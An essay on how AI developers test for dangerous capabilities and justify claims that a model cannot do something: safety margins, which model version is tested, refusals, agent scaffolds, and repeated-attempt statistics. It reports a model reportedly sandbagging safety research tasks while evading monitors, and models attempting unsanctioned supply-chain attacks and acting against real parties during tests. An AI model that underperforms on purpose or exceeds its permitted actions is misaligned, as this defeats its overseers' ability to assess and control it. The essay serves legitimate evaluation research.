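Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and the model scores 38%. The inability claim holds if more elicitation could add only 8 points, bringing the model to 46%, but fails if it could add 26, bringing the model to 64%. Both gains come from METR's experiment with GPT-4, so both are plausible. The developer can support its claim without knowing the exact gain, but it needs good reason to think that the gain would be less than 22 points, the distance from 38% to 60%.

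Part of the distance between the score and the threshold could be due to chance. If the score of 38% comes from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, the model solved 19 of them, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points on either side. The true score could be about 51%, which leaves less than 9 points for missing elicitation. An elicitation gap of 8 points would put the model only just below the threshold. Under METR's protocol, a developer has to repeat the tests until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or treat the model as above it.

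Test points are also an awkward unit for a margin, because eight points near the bottom of the scale may represent a very different improvement from eight points in the middle. METR therefore prefers a continuous score based on how long the tasks take people, in which each level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. A margin of one level should then represent roughly the same improvement anywhere on the scale, though METR hadn't yet confirmed this by experiment.

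In 2024, METR also proposed a very cautious bound. METR thought that keeping, using or releasing a model that scored below one hour, or scaling it up as much as fourfold, was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. This bound is too low to be useful for a model that can do a day's work.

Developers can also build the margin into the threshold by setting it conservatively, as Goemans and colleagues do. A developer risks counting the same margin several times. In the example, the 22 points might have to cover sampling error, secret methods, secret data and whatever researchers invent next year. The margin may be large enough for each of these separately but too small for all of them together.

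Google's safety margin also has to cover progress between assessments. The company sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Any margin used up by that progress is not available to cover elicitation that the testers missed. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may also update the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but without published numbers an outsider can't distinguish a correction from a convenient adjustment.

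Anthropic previously expressed its margin in words. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Applying that phrase requires an estimate of the gap.

### How anyone could know the gap

A test doesn't show how much higher a model could score with better elicitation, but testers can estimate this from models that people have studied for a long time. They can compare those models' first scores with their best later ones and assume that a new model has about as much room to improve. METR proposes an adjustment of this kind, in which developers estimate what a model could do after some number of additional months of elicitation.

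The weakness is that new models may differ from old ones. The gap may have shrunk if developers now build into training what outsiders once had to add, or grown if models can now make good use of tools and computing power that earlier ones could not have used well. Estimates from several recent models on similar tasks would be much more useful than one from GPT-4, but they would still give only a rough range.

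A developer could also turn METR's question about another team into an experiment by giving the model to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's work and measuring how far the new score exceeds the old one. If the second team gains 2 points in a month, a similar attacker probably won't gain 22. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker with different data, and it may be no evidence at all about a method that neither team knows.

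Anthropic found this hard in practice. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortcomings it reported in October 2024, after a year under its first policy. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n (generating several answers and submitting the best) or chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers), though Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The policy also mentioned a buffer large enough for a sixfold scale-up, but Anthropic hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish it. It couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

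A sixfold buffer is near the low end of the AI Security Institute's range of five- to twentyfold gains. If the two figures are comparable, a developer that missed all of those gains would have used up most of the buffer if they were fivefold, and far exceeded it if they were twentyfold. Anthropic missed only some techniques in some tests, so it probably lost much less, but its buffer also had to cover the growth of its models.

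After release, users' results provide further evidence of whether elicitation was adequate, and Google includes monitoring for such evidence in its risk assessments. If users get much more out of a hosted model than the testers did, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. But a developer that has made the weights public can't recall the copies, and it may learn how much the testers missed at the same time as everyone else.

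## Which version of the model was tested

An argument that elicitation was adequate starts from the premise that refusals and other safeguards did not hold back the tested version. Developers produce several versions of a model on the way to release, and these can score very differently on the same task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are short programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The difference came from the safeguards, so the 2.4% figure is almost no evidence of Astra's skill.

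### From base model to product

A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. For example, it may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions. In post-training, the developer teaches it to answer questions, use tools and refuse harmful requests, and saves copies called checkpoints along the way. Most developers then add filters, also called classifiers, which scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

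A pre-mitigation model is a version from before the developer applied these safeguards. The term overlaps with "helpful-only model", but a pre-mitigation model may still refuse some requests, because its training text contains many examples of people refusing and the developer hasn't trained it to comply.

| Version | What a low score shows | Why the model might still be capable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Very little | It doesn't reliably follow instructions or use tools |
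| Early checkpoint | The model did badly at that stage | Later training may have added the skill |
| Pre-mitigation model | The model did badly without added safeguards | It may decline anyway, and it may be an early version |
| Helpful-only model | The model probably lacks the skill, if the other premises hold | Its special training may have weakened it or left some reluctance |
| Released model, filters off | The model gives little help when no filter intervenes | It still has its training to refuse |
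| Released model, filters on | An ordinary user gets little help | A filter or a refusal may have stopped it |

Tests of the released model with its filters on help show whether the safeguards work, but an inability claim is about what the model could do without them. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in another of OpenAI's cyber tests, which includes many requests that OpenAI still wants it to refuse. Someone who took that figure as a measure of skill would conclude that Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, was nearly harmless.

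### Telling a refusal from a failure

When a model refuses a question, testers learn how the developer trained it to behave, but not whether it knows the answer. They can usually spot an open refusal in the transcript, but they still have to decide how to score it.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives a conservative upper bound. One of its biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Astra scored 63.33% (38 correct answers), below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. Counting refusals and deliberately limited answers as correct raised the score to 90% (54 correct answers), so whether Astra reached the threshold depended on how OpenAI scored 16 answers.

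SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves out refused questions and reports accuracy on the rest. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44 on this test, or about 86%. This is only an estimate, because it assumes the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. Those questions are probably more dangerous and may also be harder.

Counting refusals as correct is the safer method for an inability claim, but it becomes less informative the more a model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem, since Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some tests. Some of its reported scores jumped, and OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training, not to new ability. On a different test, which involved fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, counting refusals as correct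 raised Astra's score only from 41% to 45%, still below the 54% threshold, so open refusals can't explain the low score.

Neither method detects when a model answers the question but leaves out something important. Testers can check for this by giving the same task to a helpful-only version, or by setting a harmless task that needs the same skill. If a model gives precise advice on a procedure with a harmless microbe but vague advice on the same procedure with a dangerous one, it is probably withholding details it could give.

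### Is a helpful-only model enough?

A developer can make a helpful-only version either by running the usual post-training without the part that teaches refusal or by training a finished model further to comply, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. The developer can then use this one version to test many skills, which is more convenient than training the model separately on each dangerous task.

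Josh Clymer of Redwood Research sets out an argument that prompting a helpful-only model is enough:

1. The developer lists the behaviours that could make the model score below its real ability. Clymer names harm aversion, imitation of humans and sandbagging, but he doesn't claim that the list is complete.
2. It argues that helpful-only training removes most of them. This works for behaviours that Clymer calls "unconcentrated", meaning that a model that shows them in the test is also likely to show them during helpful-only training. A model that is reluctant to discuss one toxin will probably be reluctant about many other dangerous subjects. If the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the training, the training will push against that reluctance again and again.
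3. It argues that the remaining behaviours are unlikely. Helpful-only training might never encounter sandbagging that a model saves for a few important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence that it isn't happening.

The argument is fairly convincing for harm aversion. It is weaker for imitation of humans, because helpful-only training may itself use answers that people wrote or graded, which could reinforce the imitation. Imitating humans can make a model perform much worse, since the best method for a person isn't always the best for a model. Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent trained to work as people do might have done worse.

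Later evidence has most weakened the claim that the remaining behaviours are unlikely. Clymer wrote in 2025 that he didn't think the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This doesn't show that Astra held back in its capability tests, but a developer can no longer assume that its model wouldn't. The argument from helpful-only training is therefore incomplete without evidence on this.

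There are also objections to the helpful-only version itself:

- **It may be less capable than the released model.** Further training can damage existing skills, and a developer may put less work into a version that no customer will use.
- **It may keep traces of refusal.** Training might stop the model from openly refusing but leave it with a habit of giving short or vague answers about dangerous subjects.
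- **It may predate later capability training.** If the developer makes the helpful-only version from an early checkpoint and then spends another month improving the main model, the helpful-only version will miss those improvements.

OpenAI published scores for both versions of Astra on three of its tests for the Critical biology threshold, so readers can compare the two versions.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
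|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and these differences could be due to chance. Such small differences suggest that refusals weren't lowering Astra's scores much, perhaps because the tasks are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The results also show that a helpful-only score isn't automatically an upper bound on capability. For the protein test, OpenAI sensibly reports the higher of the two scores.

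Similar scores from the two versions don't rule out a problem that affects both. In an older protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Refusal training probably doesn't explain the zeros, because the helpful-only version also failed. But it would be odd for a stronger model to have lost the skill completely, so I wouldn't treat the zeros as good evidence of inability.

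A developer can partly answer these objections by giving both versions harmless tasks from the same field. If the helpful-only version is just as good at ordinary biology or programming, its special training probably hasn't weakened it, and it probably hasn't missed much of the later training. These tasks wouldn't reveal reluctance that appears only on dangerous subjects.

### The dispute over o1's checkpoints

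In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Some results in its system card came from checkpoints other than the released model, and OpenAI ran its dangerous capability tests on a near-final one. It regarded the later changes as incremental improvements, such as better instruction following, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

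Critics objected that the card didn't properly describe the model people were using. They also worried that if a company gets used to testing one version and releasing another, a few modest adjustments could one day take a model past a threshold without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's position was reasonable if the model was far below the thresholds and the changes really were small. But better instruction following alone can raise a test score. A model that fails because it puts its answer in the wrong format may pass once it uses the right one. The judgment should therefore rest on how far the score could have moved between the checkpoint and the release, which a developer can measure by repeating some of the tests on the final model.

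Outside evaluators face the same difficulty, because they usually need access before the model is finished. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested o1 before its deployment, and AISI later tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Some evaluators also see a later version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released system. That work looked for security holes in the product rather than measuring dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement would work for capability tests.

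### What the testers of GPT-6 Astra received

OpenAI chose which version of Astra to test according to the capability threshold. It tested for High capability in biology with a version that could refuse, and adjusted the scores for refusals. For Critical capability, which involves many subjects that OpenAI deliberately trains its models to refuse, it reported helpful-only results.

SecureBio had the widest choice of versions. It received a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards, and OpenAI's production classifiers were off during the capability tests. Astra's headline score on a virology test, a record 57.8%, came from the ordinary pre-release checkpoint rather than the helpful-only one, and excluded refused questions. The helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from published papers,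 compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version that OpenAI calls representative. Apollo wanted to know how the released model would tend to behave, which depends partly on its safety training, so a helpful-only model would have been a poor choice.

Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI's summary of these results doesn't specify which safeguards were active. This hardly matters for the 86 successes, but it matters if the seven failures are used as evidence of inability, because safeguards could have made Astra refuse. Refusal probably wasn't the main cause, since Astra successfully attacked browsers and mobile phones in the same set of challenges, but readers can't rule it out for a particular task.

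AISI tested Astra before its release with its cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that the classifiers are designed to block unsanctioned activity, so turning them off let the testers measure what the model attempts when nothing blocks it. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, to see whether it would attack software outside the exercise, for instance by slipping malicious code into an open-source project. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

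GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI gives a different figure for AISI's test, 60 of 499 samples (about 12%). That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Neither account explains why its figure differs from the other's, and the figures may come from different sets of runs.

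These numbers measure what the models tried to do, so they are poor evidence of what the models can do. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it never tried to attack anything outside the exercise. Changing Astra's instructions cut its attacks from 60 to 2 without changing its skill. A language model simulated the target, so even a completed attack might have failed against a real server.

AISI did measure capability in its later test on a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show how the public versions would perform. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra each broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Sol's failure is much better evidence of inability than a failure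 by the public product would be, because the safeguards can't have caused it.

Testing without filters also carries a risk. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI switched off the classifiers and allowed internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do. AISI has also reported that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers may respond by cutting off the internet or restricting the model's tools, but this can lower the score for reasons unrelated to refusals.

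## Tools and agent scaffolding

A model that never refuses can still fail a task because it has no good way to act. A language model only produces text, and the scaffold, also called a harness, turns that text into actions. The second premise of the argument is that testers gave the model suitable tools and a scaffold that let it use them well.

### How a scaffold works

Most scaffolds run a loop. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, and the model writes an action, such as a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model picks its next action. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget. Researchers call the standard simple version ReAct.

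In the invented web server task, the model might first send an ordinary username to see how the login page responds, and then a very long one. The scaffold reports that the connection dropped. The model requests the crash log, finds where the program stopped, and adjusts its next attempt.

A command line is the most flexible tool because it lets the model run any program on the machine, including programs it has written. A browser lets it read documentation and use websites. A file editor lets it change one line of a long program without retyping the rest.

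The scaffold also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack can easily exceed that limit. The simplest remedy is to delete the oldest messages, but the model then loses whatever it learned from them. Another is compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier conversation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used compaction whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. The scaffold also determines whether the model can still see its private reasoning from earlier steps.

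Some scaffolds use several copies of a model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe. Before every action, one copy suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe runs only the highest-rated action. According to the AI Security Institute, the copies in other designs criticise each other's work or debate the answer.

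*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, suggests that adding parts to an agent's scaffold helps a lot at first and then much less. An agent can't work at all without a loop or any tools. A command line, read and write access to files, and a file of background notes quickly raise its success rate, while further work on the scaffold mostly improves safety and convenience. The study presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

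### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much agents' performance could improve with better elicitation. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. It had used none of them to develop its agents. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point the scores had levelled off.

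METR first kept the scaffold the same and changed the model. With a basic scaffold that could only run command-line and Python code, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after months of further training, solved 30%. This gain (26 points before rounding) was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

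METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three stages:

- It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in method for calling tools.
- It added tools for file editing, browsing, images and structured reasoning, and made the agent more robust.
- It had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose the best one.

The final agent solved 38% of the tasks, an 8-point gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

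METR also ran GPT-4 in two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent, even though METR had first given the LangChain agent a way to handle long outputs and commands that hang. Without that change, the LangChain agent performed very poorly. A tester who chose either agent because it was popular would have underestimated GPT-4.

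METR said its estimates might be too high for two reasons. It had favoured tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and for some families it checked beforehand that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least something. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompts would probably have raised the 5%.

METR gave more reasons why its estimates might be too low. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 on similar tasks, so dangerous skills might have more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It also put less effort into the GPT-3.5 agents. This may have exaggerated the difference between the two models and made the elicitation gain look too small by comparison.

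For an inability claim, the reasons METR's estimate of an 8-point gain may be too low matter more than the reasons it may be too high. The most serious is the choice of tasks, since hacking made up only about 2% of the total weight. Project Naptime's gain on software flaws was 66 points, so METR's figure is a poor guide to what specialised tools could add.

### One model, two harnesses

The choice of scaffold can still make a large difference for much newer models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. It doesn't measure any dangerous capability, but it gives an unusually clear comparison of two scaffolds. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

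ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every company's models the same minimal interface in its Standard harness. The model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

These were the best scores on each harness, and they came from different reasoning settings. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, higher than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games that both harnesses solved. Testers who saw only the 62.7% and gave Astra a larger budget would therefore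 have missed the main problem, which was the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how ARC Prize's harness lowered the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

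OpenAI looked for the fault because the low score was puzzling and because it had a commercial reason to want a higher score. A developer has much less reason to question its model's low score on a hacking test.

The difference may be larger here than on most tests because the games depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier. But an attacker moving through a company network also has to remember which machines it has tried and which passwords it has found, so a scaffold that deletes this information could plausibly make a capable model look incapable of hacking too.

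The Standard harness is still a good test for ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare models under equal conditions, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, likewise gave all the models in their main experiment the same simple scaffold, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. But an inability claim needs the best score the relevant actor could get, which a fair comparison between companies may not provide.

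A better harness doesn't have to be complicated. ARC Prize (2026) found that one winning entry in a contest on the same benchmark got its best score with all of its extra components switched off.

### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

Developers now train models heavily to use tools over long tasks. If that training already provides most of what METR had to add by hand, testers might reasonably use a simple scaffold and spend their time on something else.

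The best evidence for this view is METR's February 2026 comparison of agent scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Critics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, limited models' performance, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe.

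Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result. One explanation is that both products were built for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering further help when there was no user.

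METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better in it. Similar evidence comes from software repair, where *Harness Engineering* reports a score of at least 74% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold.

The main contrary evidence comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models in three scaffolds on general research tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, this held on the easier tasks, where the difference between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for the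 weakest model to 3 for Opus. On the harder tasks, however, Opus had the largest difference of the three.

The 28-point difference probably overstates the effect of dividing up the work. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a different way to search the web, and it had no file editor. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have replaced reasoning that the models would normally do. The figure leaves out runs that a software error spoiled, and counting those as failures halves the difference to 14 points.

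Starace gives a good reason not to rely on one scaffold for every model. A scaffold that writes a full plan before it acts gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the best score of any combination of model and scaffold on the harder tasks, 86%, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its worst score on the easier tasks, 23%.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. METR compared competent scaffolds and found little difference, while ARC Prize compared a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning with one that keeps it. Newer models probably gain less from clever arrangements of agents, but they can still perform much worse when the scaffold lacks something they rely on. Training may increase that reliance. OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning, which may be why they do so badly without it.

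### Scaffolds and tools for hacking

The clearest gains from specialised tools have been in hacking. In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With ordinary tools, no model completed an attack on any of them. The researchers then added Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a general instruction, such as "move to this machine", into detailed commands. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more.

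The researchers had built some of Incalmo specifically for these networks, so it would need new parts to threaten real ones. But testers who concluded from the first result that the models couldn't attack a network would have underestimated what the models could do with a better tool.

Anthropic later repeated one of the simulations with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it only a command line and the standard hacking tools in Kali Linux. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials, whereas the older Sonnet 3.5 had stopped without scanning the target network. This partly supports the view that better models need less help, but Sonnet 4.5 still couldn't make meaningful progress on five of nine networks without the special toolkit.

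Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one mid-strength model in five scaffolds on 33 hacking challenges.

| Scaffold | Challenges solved (of 33) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Codex | 15 |
| GCAI, a small scaffold of about 1,300 lines | 10 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 |
| CAI, a cybersecurity framework | 7 |
| At least one of four scaffolds (all except Mistral Vibe) | 17 |
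| The same four, sharing their findings | 19 |

The small scaffold solved two challenges, each within four minutes, on which both Claude Code and Codex ran out of time. A failure in one good scaffold is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it looks. However, using four scaffolds also means making four attempts, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't show that four attempts with Claude Code alone would have done worse. CAI's low score may partly reflect its limit of $10 per run. Most of the team work for a company that develops cybersecurity agents, so independent replication would help.

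The scaffold can also affect refusals. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a purpose-built scaffold called ARTEMIS significantly outperformed five others, including Codex and Claude Code. The same underlying models refused in some of the other scaffolds but not in ARTEMIS, which may explain part of its advantage. The other scaffolds also couldn't work for ten hours or more, so they stopped early and mostly reported flaws that an ordinary scanner could find.

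A model may not use a tool it is given. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six models the tools in Kali Linux, added others based on their own experience of security testing, and wrote short instructions for them. When the models attacked websites, only GPT-5.5 visibly used a tool for discovering hidden pages. Attacks failed mainly because the models didn't find the vulnerable pages. Telling the models which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 22 points, which gives a rough upper estimate of what a perfect search tool could have added.

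### What a developer has to show

A developer that relies on this premise should first show that it compared several scaffolds on the same model and tasks. The comparison should include a simple loop, the developer's own agent product and at least one scaffold made for the dangerous task. Starace notes that even one alternative can reveal whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. The developer should also state how each scaffold handles old messages and past reasoning, since those settings alone lowered Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points.

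The developer should base the inability claim on the best result that any scaffold achieves with this particular model, because an average would hide the result of the scaffold an attacker would choose. If different scaffolds solve different tasks, the developer can count a task as solved when any of them solves it. Both methods let luck raise the score slightly, but for an inability claim, overestimating capability errs on the safe side.

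The tools should match those of the actor in the risk model. Even a novice can download Kali Linux and a public coding agent, so a model that fails a test without them might still succeed in a novice's hands. A state could pay engineers to build a toolkit like Incalmo for its target, and a developer whose claim covers states would have to build one too or leave a wider safety margin. If testers cut off internet access to contain the model, they should supply the manuals and software that an attacker would find online.

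A powerful toolkit also makes a success harder to interpret, because the success may be due mostly to the toolkit. ARC Prize makes this point about a harness that let Astra write and run its own code, where the score measures the model and its tools together. An inability claim should start from the combined score, since an attacker would use both. But if a much weaker model does almost as well with the same toolkit, the new model may not add much to the danger. Developers can check this by running an older model with the same tools.

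## Compute budgets, reasoning effort and repeated attempts

A model with good tools can still fail because the testers stop it too soon. The third premise of the argument is that the model had enough computing effort. Testers can spend that effort in three ways:

- They can let the model reason for longer before each action or answer. Developers usually offer this as a setting, from low to maximum.
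- They can let each run go on for longer, so that the agent has time to explore, notice its mistakes and recover.
- They can make more attempts, starting the task from the beginning each time.

In the invented web server task, more reasoning might help the model work out the memory layout before it sends anything. A longer run would let it try fifty usernames instead of five. A new attempt would help if the model had adopted a wrong theory of the flaw early on and stuck with it.

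More attempts can't always make up for a small token budget per attempt. If an attack takes at least 30 million tokens, a model will fail a thousand attempts of 5 million tokens each, even though those attempts use 5 billion tokens in total.

Reasoning effort is usually the easiest of the three to deal with, because testers can run both the highest setting and a lower one. The lower setting is worth checking because McFadyen and colleagues cite research in which longer reasoning made performance worse. The setting may matter less than the scaffold, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

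### Counting repeated attempts

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, has a simple formula if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about 95% in 300. A tester who makes five attempts will see only failures 95% of the time, so the tester and an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

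Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from the attempts they recorded. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use the standard estimator, which comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and the testers want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give only 67%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, which is the wrong direction for an inability claim.

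The estimator can't calculate pass@k when k exceeds the number of recorded attempts, so ten attempts can't give pass@100. It also returns zero for every k when no attempt succeeded, and inability claims rely on such results.

Testers who see no successes can still put an upper bound on the success rate. After n failures in a row, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, provided n is fairly large. Three hundred failures therefore rule out a rate above 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still give an attacker with 100 attempts a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker has less than a 5% chance, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row on that one task. Few testers will run that many attempts, so for most tasks they need other evidence that the model can't succeed, such as transcripts in which it never gets near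 a solution.

### Why an average success rate misleads

The first formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose that one task in ten has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts will almost certainly solve the one task and none of the other nine. The model therefore solves about 10% of the tasks, whereas applying the formula to the average would give 63%.

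To avoid this mistake, testers should calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average. They still need a way to predict the results of many attempts from a few. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one approach, which fits a distribution to the success rates across problems and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. The prediction is difficult when success rates are very low. A task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts and a task that it can never solve will both usually show ten failures in ten attempts, but after a thousand attempts the model will probably have solved the first. The prediction for large k therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the distribution assumes, and testers have hardly any data on this.

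The uneven case can be better or worse than the even one, depending on what the attacker wants. Someone who has to break into one particular company can't succeed with the model if that company's system is among the nine in ten it can't breach, but a criminal willing to rob any company can succeed against the remaining one in ten. An average success rate of 1% doesn't show that the model can reliably breach some systems.

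### Whether the attacker can pick out the success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts was right. This assumes that somebody can tell which attempt was right. Best-of-n drops that assumption and counts only the answer that a selector picks from n attempts. The selector could be a person, a program or another model. Best-of-n equals pass@n if the selector is perfect, but generating more answers doesn't help if the selector picks at random.

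Hackers can often tell with near certainty which of their attempts worked. As Wei and colleagues point out, a working exploit gives the attacker access or reveals hidden information, and a correctly decrypted message is readable. An attacker can therefore run a hundred attempts overnight and check in the morning for one that worked.

Wei and colleagues also separate targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets where failed attempts have lasting effects. They allow only one attempt against the second kind, because a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses and a website may block the attacker's address. This limit seems a little too strict, because an attacker can often practise on a copy of the software first, or move on to another company that runs the same version.

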